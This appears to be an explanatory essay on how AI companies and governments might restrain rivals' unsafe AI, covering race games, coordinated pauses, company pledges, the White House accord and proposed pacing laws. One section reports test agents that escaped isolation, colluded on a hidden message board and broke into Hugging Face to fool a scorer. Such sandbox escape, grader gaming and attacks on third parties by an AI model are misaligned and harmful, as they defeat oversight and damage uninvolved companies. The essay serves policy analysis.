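# Stopping competitors from deploying unsafe AI: agreement, intervention and secrecy

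## Why one company's safety does not stop another's unsafe AI

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American examples, and Chinese developers are not far behind them. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Many researchers, including some at these companies, fear that such a system could be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its developers did not intend, and that it could be too capable for anyone to stop.

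A company that fears an AI catastrophe can test its own models for longer, spend more on safety research and shelve a model that fails. These measures do not stop a competitor from deploying a system that the careful company would have shelved, and if that system causes a catastrophe, the careful company suffers it too. A company, group or state that sees this coming has options ranging from setting a good example to sabotage. Even people who see the same danger disagree sharply about which options are wise, or even lawful.

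### The rival deployment problem

Writers on AI strategy have discussed this situation since 2022 as the "rival AI deployment problem". One party, usually a state, has highly convincing evidence that a rival has a more than 75% chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears that deployment would harm its interests or values. It can respond in three broad ways.

A party worried that a rival will deploy unsafe AI can acquiesce, perhaps trying to persuade the rival but doing little more. This carries no risk of conflict, but it leaves the rival to decide alone how much testing is enough and what the system is for. The party can also seek an agreement before deployment on which safety tests the system must pass and which uses are off limits. Such an agreement is difficult because each side needs some way of knowing that the other is keeping its word. Or the party can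 threaten coercion, from sanctions to cyberattacks to military strikes. This requires no one's consent, but the rival may retaliate, and the conflict may grow beyond what either side wanted.

The set-up simplifies reality by assuming that there is one decisive moment of deployment and that a party knows how far its rival has progressed. States have often misjudged their rivals' progress. The Soviet atomic bomb came sooner than the United States expected, and in the late 1950s American analysts thought the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it did. A party that overestimates its rival may threaten force against a project that posed no near-term danger.

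In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, compares AI developers to racers crossing a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all of them. Each wants to be ahead, and anyone who runs too fast may set off a mine. Stopping does not help a cautious racer much, because the reckless ones keep running. Karnofsky argues that cautious developers therefore need enough combined power to contain the incautious ones. They have to move fast enough that nobody can overpower them, but slowly enough that they do not cause the disaster themselves. Part of that power might come from defensive deployment, the use of safe AI to protect the world against other people's dangerous AI.

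This view gives a cautious company a reason to stay near the front of AI development, but an incautious company can cite the same reason. Karnofsky warned that developers will find it easy to believe their own systems are safer than everyone else's.

### What one company's caution is worth

Suppose that five companies each carry an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77.4%, so the total risk is about 22.6%. If one company cut its own risk to zero, the total would fall by only about four percentage points, to about 18.5%. If all five halved their risk instead, the total would fall to about 11.9%.

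The problem looks worse when the companies' risks differ. If four companies each have a 2% risk and a fifth has a 20% risk, the total risk is about 26.2%. Making the four careful companies perfectly safe would still leave a 20% risk. The total would fall to about 9.6% if they stayed as they are and got the fifth company's risk down to 2%. This is why a careful company's attention turns from its own models to its rival's.

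These figures are illustrative and assume that each company's risk is independent. But the danger might lie in the technology itself, so that either every company's methods fail or none do. The combined risk from five companies would then be 5%, and one company's decision to abstain would not reduce it.

The arithmetic also treats rivals' conduct as fixed, but they may respond to a careful company's restraint. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies competing for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each company gets all the benefit of its own speed, including better odds of winning, but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. When one company slows to the pace that would be best for the three together, the other two slow only part of the way. Extra safety spending does not make up the difference.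 In the model, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers this to 53.6%, while a common limit on research lowers it to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% from a forecasting group's worked example and presents it as a scenario, so the order of the three results deserves more weight than their size.

### Why each may race although both would rather not

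In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) modeled the choice as a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster. A player who starts gains 1, but each start also does expected damage *r* to both players. When *r* is 3/4, the payoffs are as follows, with company A's first in each cell:

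| | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| A refrains | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

If B starts, A loses 1/2 by starting and 3/4 by refraining, which is A's worst outcome. If B refrains, A gains 1/4 by starting and nothing by refraining. So A does better by starting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both start and lose 1/2, although both would have preferred that neither start.

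The players face a dilemma only when the risk *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other does, so each player gains by starting whenever *r* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is worse than if neither had started whenever *r* is above 1/2. When *r* is below 1/2, both gain from racing. When *r* is above 1, even a player who cares only about itself loses by starting.

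The game changes again if the risks are not additive, as when the technology is deadly either in anyone's hands or in no one's. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be so flammable that one neighbour's candles would burn down the whole building. With *r* at 3/2, neither will light candles if each expects the other to abstain. But if one neighbour is going to light them anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. An agreement needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it. In the flammable house, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it believes the other will, so credible assurance may be enough.

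Companies also choose more than once and can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the hazard of getting ahead of safety is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can persist. When it is high, racing breaks down because each firm has too much to lose. Rivalry therefore does not by itself rule out restraint.

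Real companies may not have the preferences in the table. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky rejected the prisoner's dilemma outright. Karnofsky argued that too many developers do not want to slow down at all, because they either do not believe in the risk or accept it, and that they would welcome a careful competitor's withdrawal because it would improve their own chance of winning. In the table, such a company puts *r* at perhaps 1/4, and it has no interest in a competitor's promise to match its restraint.

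Opinion inside the American companies has since shifted. By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international way to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. But signing a petition requires little sacrifice, and this one does not show what Chinese developers want.

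*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a similar matrix for the view that countries should race, then denies that racing benefits even the country that races. It argues that advocates overrate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, the true *r* is above 1 and the remedy is to correct a mistake. Karnofsky's opponents, by contrast, may understand the odds and find them attractive.

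### Harm can come before release

External deployment means releasing an AI system to customers or the public. Internal deployment means using it inside the company that built it, for instance to write code or do AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal deployment, warned that companies might release less and keep their best systems to themselves as a competitive advantage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found that developers were increasingly using highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. New rules in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require private reports.

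An incident in July 2026 showed what can go wrong at this stage. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. They got round both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also used accounts on four other services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed, and ran code in a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Nobody had told them to attack any of these targets.

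OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. Some reasoned that the attack lay outside their assignment and took part anyway, while others refused. The investigators thought the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but OpenAI put more weight on their search for ready-made answers.

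The investigators spent only six days on the premises and concentrated on a single week. Their remit excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators said they had disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not extended the effective protections on its public products to this test. In a later experiment, running a model with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also already used monitoring elsewhere, and the improved version it had by August would have raised an alarm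 more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A competitor or regulator who judged OpenAI by its released models would not have foreseen the attack, which partly harmed companies that had no say in the test.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic and urged every frontier company to behave as if OpenAI's failure had been its own.

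The law does not yet deal adequately with harm of this kind. The European Commission has been examining the episode and an earlier one in May. In the May episode, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But lawyers dispute how far the EU's AI Act covers testing before release, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

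Internal deployment also makes mutual restraint between rivals harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm's new capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond, so it gains more by cheating on a mutual slowdown.

### The means of influence

Setting an example is the mildest way to influence a competitor. A company shows that it can operate safely and still succeed commercially, and hopes that others will copy it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". It works best for precautions that cost little, since a rival can adopt them without falling behind.

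Persuasion means trying to change the rival's beliefs through published evidence, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour or private argument. In the payoff table, this means raising the rival's estimate of *r*, but a modest increase may not change what the rival does. A company that races gladly at 1/4 still races at 3/4, though reluctantly.

An agreement is meant to change what each company expects the others to do. Companies might agree on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it, or on a coordinated pause, in which several developers stop specified work together on stated conditions. Either needs verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping its promise, and either may conflict with antitrust law, which forbids many agreements that restrict competition. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip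 companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

Intervention is action to stop or delay a rival's project without the rival's consent. Its mildest form is denial of access. A company can refuse to sell a competitor access to its models, or stop publishing research that would help the competitor. A state can block the sale of advanced chips. The target may find another supplier or learn to do without.

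A law can compel companies that nobody has managed to persuade. It can require tests, make the largest projects subject to licensing, or ban some of them. But a national law applies only in the country that passes it, so a rival abroad is not bound by such rules unless its own government passes similar ones or signs a treaty.

Sabotage, the most forceful means, damages a rival's computers, models or research. States have used it against weapons programmes, usually delaying them but seldom ending them permanently. A state might also threaten sabotage to deter a rival. A company that sabotaged a competitor would ordinarily be committing crimes. Some writers on AI safety have imagined a more permanent measure called a pivotal act, a single action that would prevent anyone from building an unsafe AI, usually carried out with the help of a safe and very powerful one.

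## The case for agreement among AI companies

A company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to rivals that keep going. If the leading companies agree to slow down together, their ranking stays roughly the same and they all gain time to make their systems safe. Such an agreement will work only if most developers would accept restraint when their rivals do, and it is worth having if companies can arrange it sooner than governments could impose a slowdown.

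Karnofsky doubted in 2025 that enough developers wanted to slow down, but evidence to the contrary emerged the following year. Anthropic made a conditional statement in June, more than 1,100 employees issued an appeal in July, and the heads of rival companies endorsed a slower pace in September. That month Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly endorsed an essay calling on the industry to slow down, three months after a sceptic quoted in Scientific American had said he "would never slow down".

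An AI company's chief executive can postpone a training run in a day, while a legislature may need years to pass a law and set up an agency to apply it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an agreement needs few signatures. These companies also know what their systems can do before outsiders find out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of a federal framework in September 2026. But he said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

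### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

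A company's promise to stop competing with the leader and lend it researchers and computers would reduce the pressure on the leader. A leader with a rival three months behind must weigh every extra month of testing against the loss of its lead. If the rival drops out and helps instead, the leader can use those months for testing. A company can make this promise alone, without negotiating beforehand.

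The assistance clause in OpenAI's charter leaves almost everything to OpenAI's judgment. It names no outsider to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious or how likely it is to succeed. Assistance might mean sharing a few safety methods or handing over most of the company's computing power. The condition that the rival must come close to building AGI "before we do" is especially hard to apply in a tight race, because two level companies can each believe they are ahead. If every frontier company adopted the same clause and regarded itself as the most responsible, none would give way.

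The clause also doesn't specify how fast the surviving project should go. It removes one reason to hurry, but a confident leader could still hurry.

### A pause set off by a failed test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a more detailed arrangement. If tests found dangerous capabilities in one company's model, all the companies would stop related work. Such capabilities include the ability to manipulate people, find weaknesses in software or develop biological weapons.

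Under the scheme, a developer or an outside body tests each frontier model. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, and does not release them. The developer also restricts access to similar models that customers already use and stops publishing related research. Other developers then learn of the failure, directly or through a third party, and take the same steps with their own similar models.

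During the pause, the first developer would isolate the failed model, guard it against theft, study why it failed and try to make it safer. Developers would resume work only when they reached agreed safety thresholds. Participants would also have to keep the weights of their frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, because a company cannot withdraw access to a model once anyone can download its weights.

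This design gives companies more reason to test honestly. A company that stops alone after finding a danger loses ground to its rivals, which gives it a reason not to look very hard. If the rivals have to stop too, a company loses less by being honest. Honesty still has some disadvantage, especially for a company that is about to overtake the others, which loses more from a pause than one that is falling behind.

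Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in what would make a developer comply.

| Version | How a pause begins | What holds developers to it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself after a failed test | Public pressure |
| Collective agreement | Developers agree in advance on the conditions for pausing | Their promises to each other, possibly in a binding contract |
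| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | Their agreements with the auditor |
| Law | A statute requires tests and a pause after a failure | A regulator, probably with power to impose fines |

Companies could start a voluntary agreement immediately, but any developer could leave it just as quickly. A law would bind even companies that don't want to take part, but it would lose the speed that makes company action attractive. A shared auditor is an intermediate option that could see results from several companies and notify the others. This might also ease some of the antitrust difficulties that arise when competitors deal with each other directly.

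The hardest part of the scheme is deciding what counts as a failure. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold, because a pause is disruptive, but they also want few dangerous models to fall below it. They leave others to set the threshold and define a "similar" model. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though the word "sufficiently" makes that statement easy to accept.

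In the spring of 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly, on the grounds that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, Scientific American reported. That ability is on Alaga and Schuett's list. But neither Anthropic nor its rivals stopped developing models with similar abilities. Under a strict reading, the scheme would have required all of them to stop, while under a looser reading it would have required nothing.

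### Anthropic's conditional statement

In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark presented evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. In a repeated test where a model rewrites training code to make it run faster, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Favaro and Clark did not think AI could yet design its own successor, but they thought this could happen before most institutions were ready.

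They concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They wrote that if systems for verifying a slowdown existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The companies would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes.

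Favaro and Clark acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Arms control treaties have overcome comparable problems, but the necessary inspections and trust took decades to build. One company could pause immediately, but they thought this would mostly change which company was ahead.

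Anthropic stated an expectation rather than a binding commitment, and its conditions were demanding. At the time there were no agreed thresholds and no body to apply them, and no competitor had signed up, as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out.

Conditional promises can also fail when everyone who makes them is sincere. If two companies each promise to slow down once the other has done so, both can continue at full speed without breaking their promise. To avoid this, one has to slow down first, or both have to slow down on an agreed date.

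With more companies, one company's decision can determine whether all the others slow down. Suppose one company is willing to slow down alone, a second will slow down if one other has, a third if two have, a fourth if three have, and a fifth if four have. Once the first company slows down, the second follows, and eventually all five do. But if the first company waits for someone else, none of them slows down, although the other four are as willing as before. A small step by one company can therefore improve safety beyond its direct effect, by leading others to follow.

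### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition to Washington that later had more than 1,200 signatories. They included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. They warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

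The signatories asked only that Washington back international work on tools, both technical and institutional, that would make it possible to control the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin, name a capability at which one should, or promise anything on behalf of their employers. Someone who thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary could still sign in good conscience, so that the tools would be available if one were needed.

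The statement was still useful for coordination. Many people may privately favour restraint but believe that their counterparts elsewhere do not, and a public list of signatories corrects that mistake. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

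### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which marked a change of mind. Puel recalled in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026) that in January Amodei had thought it basically impossible to slow AI down, because authoritarian states would carry on if democracies held back.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

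Amodei also thought that extra time had become more useful. When activists and researchers called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous AI. Researchers can now study such behaviour in current models. Amodei believed the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gave companies even one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

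The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.
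3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, as far as verification allows.

ABC News reported that Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. A common requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei compared this limit to treaties that capped each side's missiles but left both with a deterrent.

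The order of the steps addresses one of the weaknesses in Anthropic's June statement, which made the company's own restraint depend on companies in several countries verifiably stopping. In September, Anthropic began with a step it could take alone and that would help make later promises verifiable. The second step also does not require Chinese participation, although this limits how far it can go. Amodei accepted that companies in democracies could not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese companies without falling behind.

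Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, and having outside evaluators confirm that the company has done so. Pacing is easier for a competitor to accept than a pause, but violations are harder to detect.

### Who endorsed what

Three rivals responded to the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

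Altman's support was the most specific. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to ABC News. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he also accepted that the shift towards safety would require some sacrifice, but made clear that pacing did not mean stopping. Musk's three words did not commit xAI to anything specific, and Hassabis's statement left room to reject almost any particular limit.

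Sceptics questioned why OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. David Sacks, who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was just a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow.

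### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, any company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino set out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

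1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
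4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The agreement has practical value. Its controls apply during training, so they address some of the dangers that arise before release. A director who receives a bad audit can no longer claim ignorance. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, where they could negotiate a stronger agreement.

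The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

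No Chinese developer signed. A company could also meet every requirement and still race, because the four layers concern whether it has working controls, and a rich company can build those without delaying the training of its next model.

### Aim, trigger, limit and penalty

The leading American companies now broadly agree that AI capabilities should not advance faster than the ability to keep AI safe. An agreement can only restrain them if it also specifies when they must act, what limits apply after that, and what the penalty is for ignoring those limits. The companies disagree much more about these points.

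Even the aim is less settled than it looks. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others did. By 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. The two positions can be reconciled if the June statement describes what Anthropic would do given verification that does not yet exist. A competitor deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's promise might reasonably want that made clear.

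Amodei now wants a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set a speed limit to keep AI from designing its own successors without human involvement. The speed limit's trigger and length are the most definite that any of the companies has offered. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the wait might initially last 60 to 90 days and that a regulator could extend it. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own and has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

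On the same day, OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said these limits could rise as human abilities grew and as confidence in safety measures increased, as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. At each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. According to ai-today.org's AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not settled the exact threshold or what would count as passing.

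Anthropic's waiting period is easy to define, but unless a regulator extended it, a company that had learned nothing about its new model's safety could put the model to work on day 91. OpenAI's thresholds would hold such a company back until it had adequate safeguards, but only if the companies could agree on how capable a model is.

OpenAI has suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word an average probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and better predictors have lower scores. The measure is precise, and companies could calculate it on the same text. But later training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that worry people most. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside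 it. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported that the two companies have begun to share data on how fast their models are improving, but disagree on how to measure progress and when to slow down.

Google, xAI and Meta have signed the accord, and Hassabis and Musk have endorsed the general direction, but their endorsements included no trigger or limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have met part of Sacks's challenge. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and Anthropic has its delay and waiting period. Each company chose its own measures and can end them without anyone else's agreement.

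No company has accepted a penalty from its rivals for breaking a shared limit. This may not matter much if the companies are like Conitzer's neighbours in the flammable house, because evaluators who can confirm that everyone is holding back may then be enough. But Favaro and Clark expected that a company would have an enormous incentive to continue in secret while its rivals paused. If they are right, confirmation alone will not sustain an agreement, and the companies will need contracts with real penalties or a government to enforce the terms.

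## The case for laws and treaties

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, while a law applies to every company in the country that passes it. This matters most when a competitor dismisses the danger or expects to win the race. Such a company will not hold back in exchange for a promise that others will do the same, but a government can inspect it, fine it or stop its training run.

Penalties also help companies that would rather hold back. In Conitzer's game with *r* at 3/4, each company gains 1/4 by starting, whatever the other does, so a fine of more than 1/4 would lead both to refrain if it were sure to be imposed. If the government caught only half of offenders, the fine would have to exceed 1/2. A company that put *r* at 1/4 would expect to gain 3/4 by starting, so stopping it would take a larger fine, but the government would not have to change the company's mind about the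 danger.

Governments, unlike companies, also answer to the public. Voters can remove legislators and courts can overrule regulators, but neither can normally replace a chief executive who takes too much risk. In early June 2026, just before Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated pause, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules for AI. It added that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

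OpenAI's plan for a federal framework called for the government to build on existing state laws, strengthen its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and prepare the country for threats to security and public safety (summarised in MLex, 2026). None of these measures would limit the speed of development, and a company that leaves the pace to governments can continue at full speed until they act. OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's position. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for companies to act jointly to pace development, with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier.

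### Yudkowsky's argument for law

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), in which he argues that governments should ban superintelligence and that private violence could not achieve the same thing. He accepts that every law ultimately rests on force, but argues that in a well-run state this force is predictable and avoidable. People know that the police will leave them alone if they pay their taxes, but they have no similar way to protect themselves from strangers who decide to attack them.

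Yudkowsky argues that how widely a law needs to apply depends on whom a product can hurt. Cigarette smoke harms people nearby, so different cities and countries can try different rules. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban on building one would have to apply everywhere. If Iceland alone allowed the necessary data centres, a company could build one there.

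This makes partial success nearly worthless. Closing one coal-fired power plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. The delay would be less than 5%, because doubling the number of researchers does not double the speed of research.

Private violence fails for the same reason. Yudkowsky argues that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy its unused chips, and if a researcher died just before making a discovery, someone else would make a different one a few months later. Violence also makes the public less sympathetic to a movement, and Yudkowsky cites statistics that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often, especially in countries with functioning police. He thinks such attacks are wrong,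 but he stresses their futility because that argument should persuade even someone desperate enough to set morality aside.

A worldwide ban would still have to be enforced, by force if necessary. If a country built a secret data centre, Yudkowsky would have the great powers tell it to shut the site down, and destroy the site with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He would do this even to North Korea, which he says probably has about 50 nuclear bombs. He doubts North Korea would use them in response, and thinks fear of their use should not undo a ban that protects all life on Earth. He wants governments to state the threat plainly in advance, because wars have started when one side misread another's warnings.

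The argument depends on the premise that a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. If some developers are much more dangerous than others, stopping the most careless one reduces the risk even while the rest continue. A delay also helps if researchers can use it to make AI safer. Taken strictly, Yudkowsky's reasoning counts against national laws as well as private attacks, since neither stops work abroad. People who think a delay would help have more reason to start with a national law.

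### Moving computing power away from capabilities research

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes four ways for the US government to slow American AI companies.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to spend all their computing power running existing models for outside customers (inference), leaving none for training new ones. They could still stockpile data for later training and find ways to run their models more efficiently, so the project regards a pause as a stopgap.

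A longer-lasting rule would require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Companies could keep earning money from their existing models.

The project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, about as much as another 5,000 chips would. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities. The quotas would cut that company's effective total for capabilities from 64,000 chips to about 10,000.

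A company might try to get around the customer quota by having a customer generate training data and send it back. To prevent this, the project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check that the computing power it reported as serving customers was actually used for that.

The safety quota is harder to enforce, because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. The project would make companies publish the code and results, so that a regulator wouldn't have to separate safety work from capabilities work. A company that used its safety quota to improve capabilities would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. But companies may keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the findings less relevant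 to frontier models. The project suggests starting with a 5% quota, working out which details companies may withhold, and then raising the quota to perhaps 25%.

Instead of setting quotas, the government could forbid companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ends. The public would get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. The delay would also postpone any chance for a misaligned model to sabotage research or shape its successor. The rule matters most if AI starts improving very quickly, so people who doubt it will have less reason to oppose the rule.

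The most ambitious proposal would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the risk from its work, and the government would require that risk to stay below a threshold, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then move faster by becoming safer, for instance by choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily.

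A limit of 1% per month is far from safe. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42%. The project calls the threshold "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It proposes 1% only because the risk of a full-speed race is 75% in its worked example.

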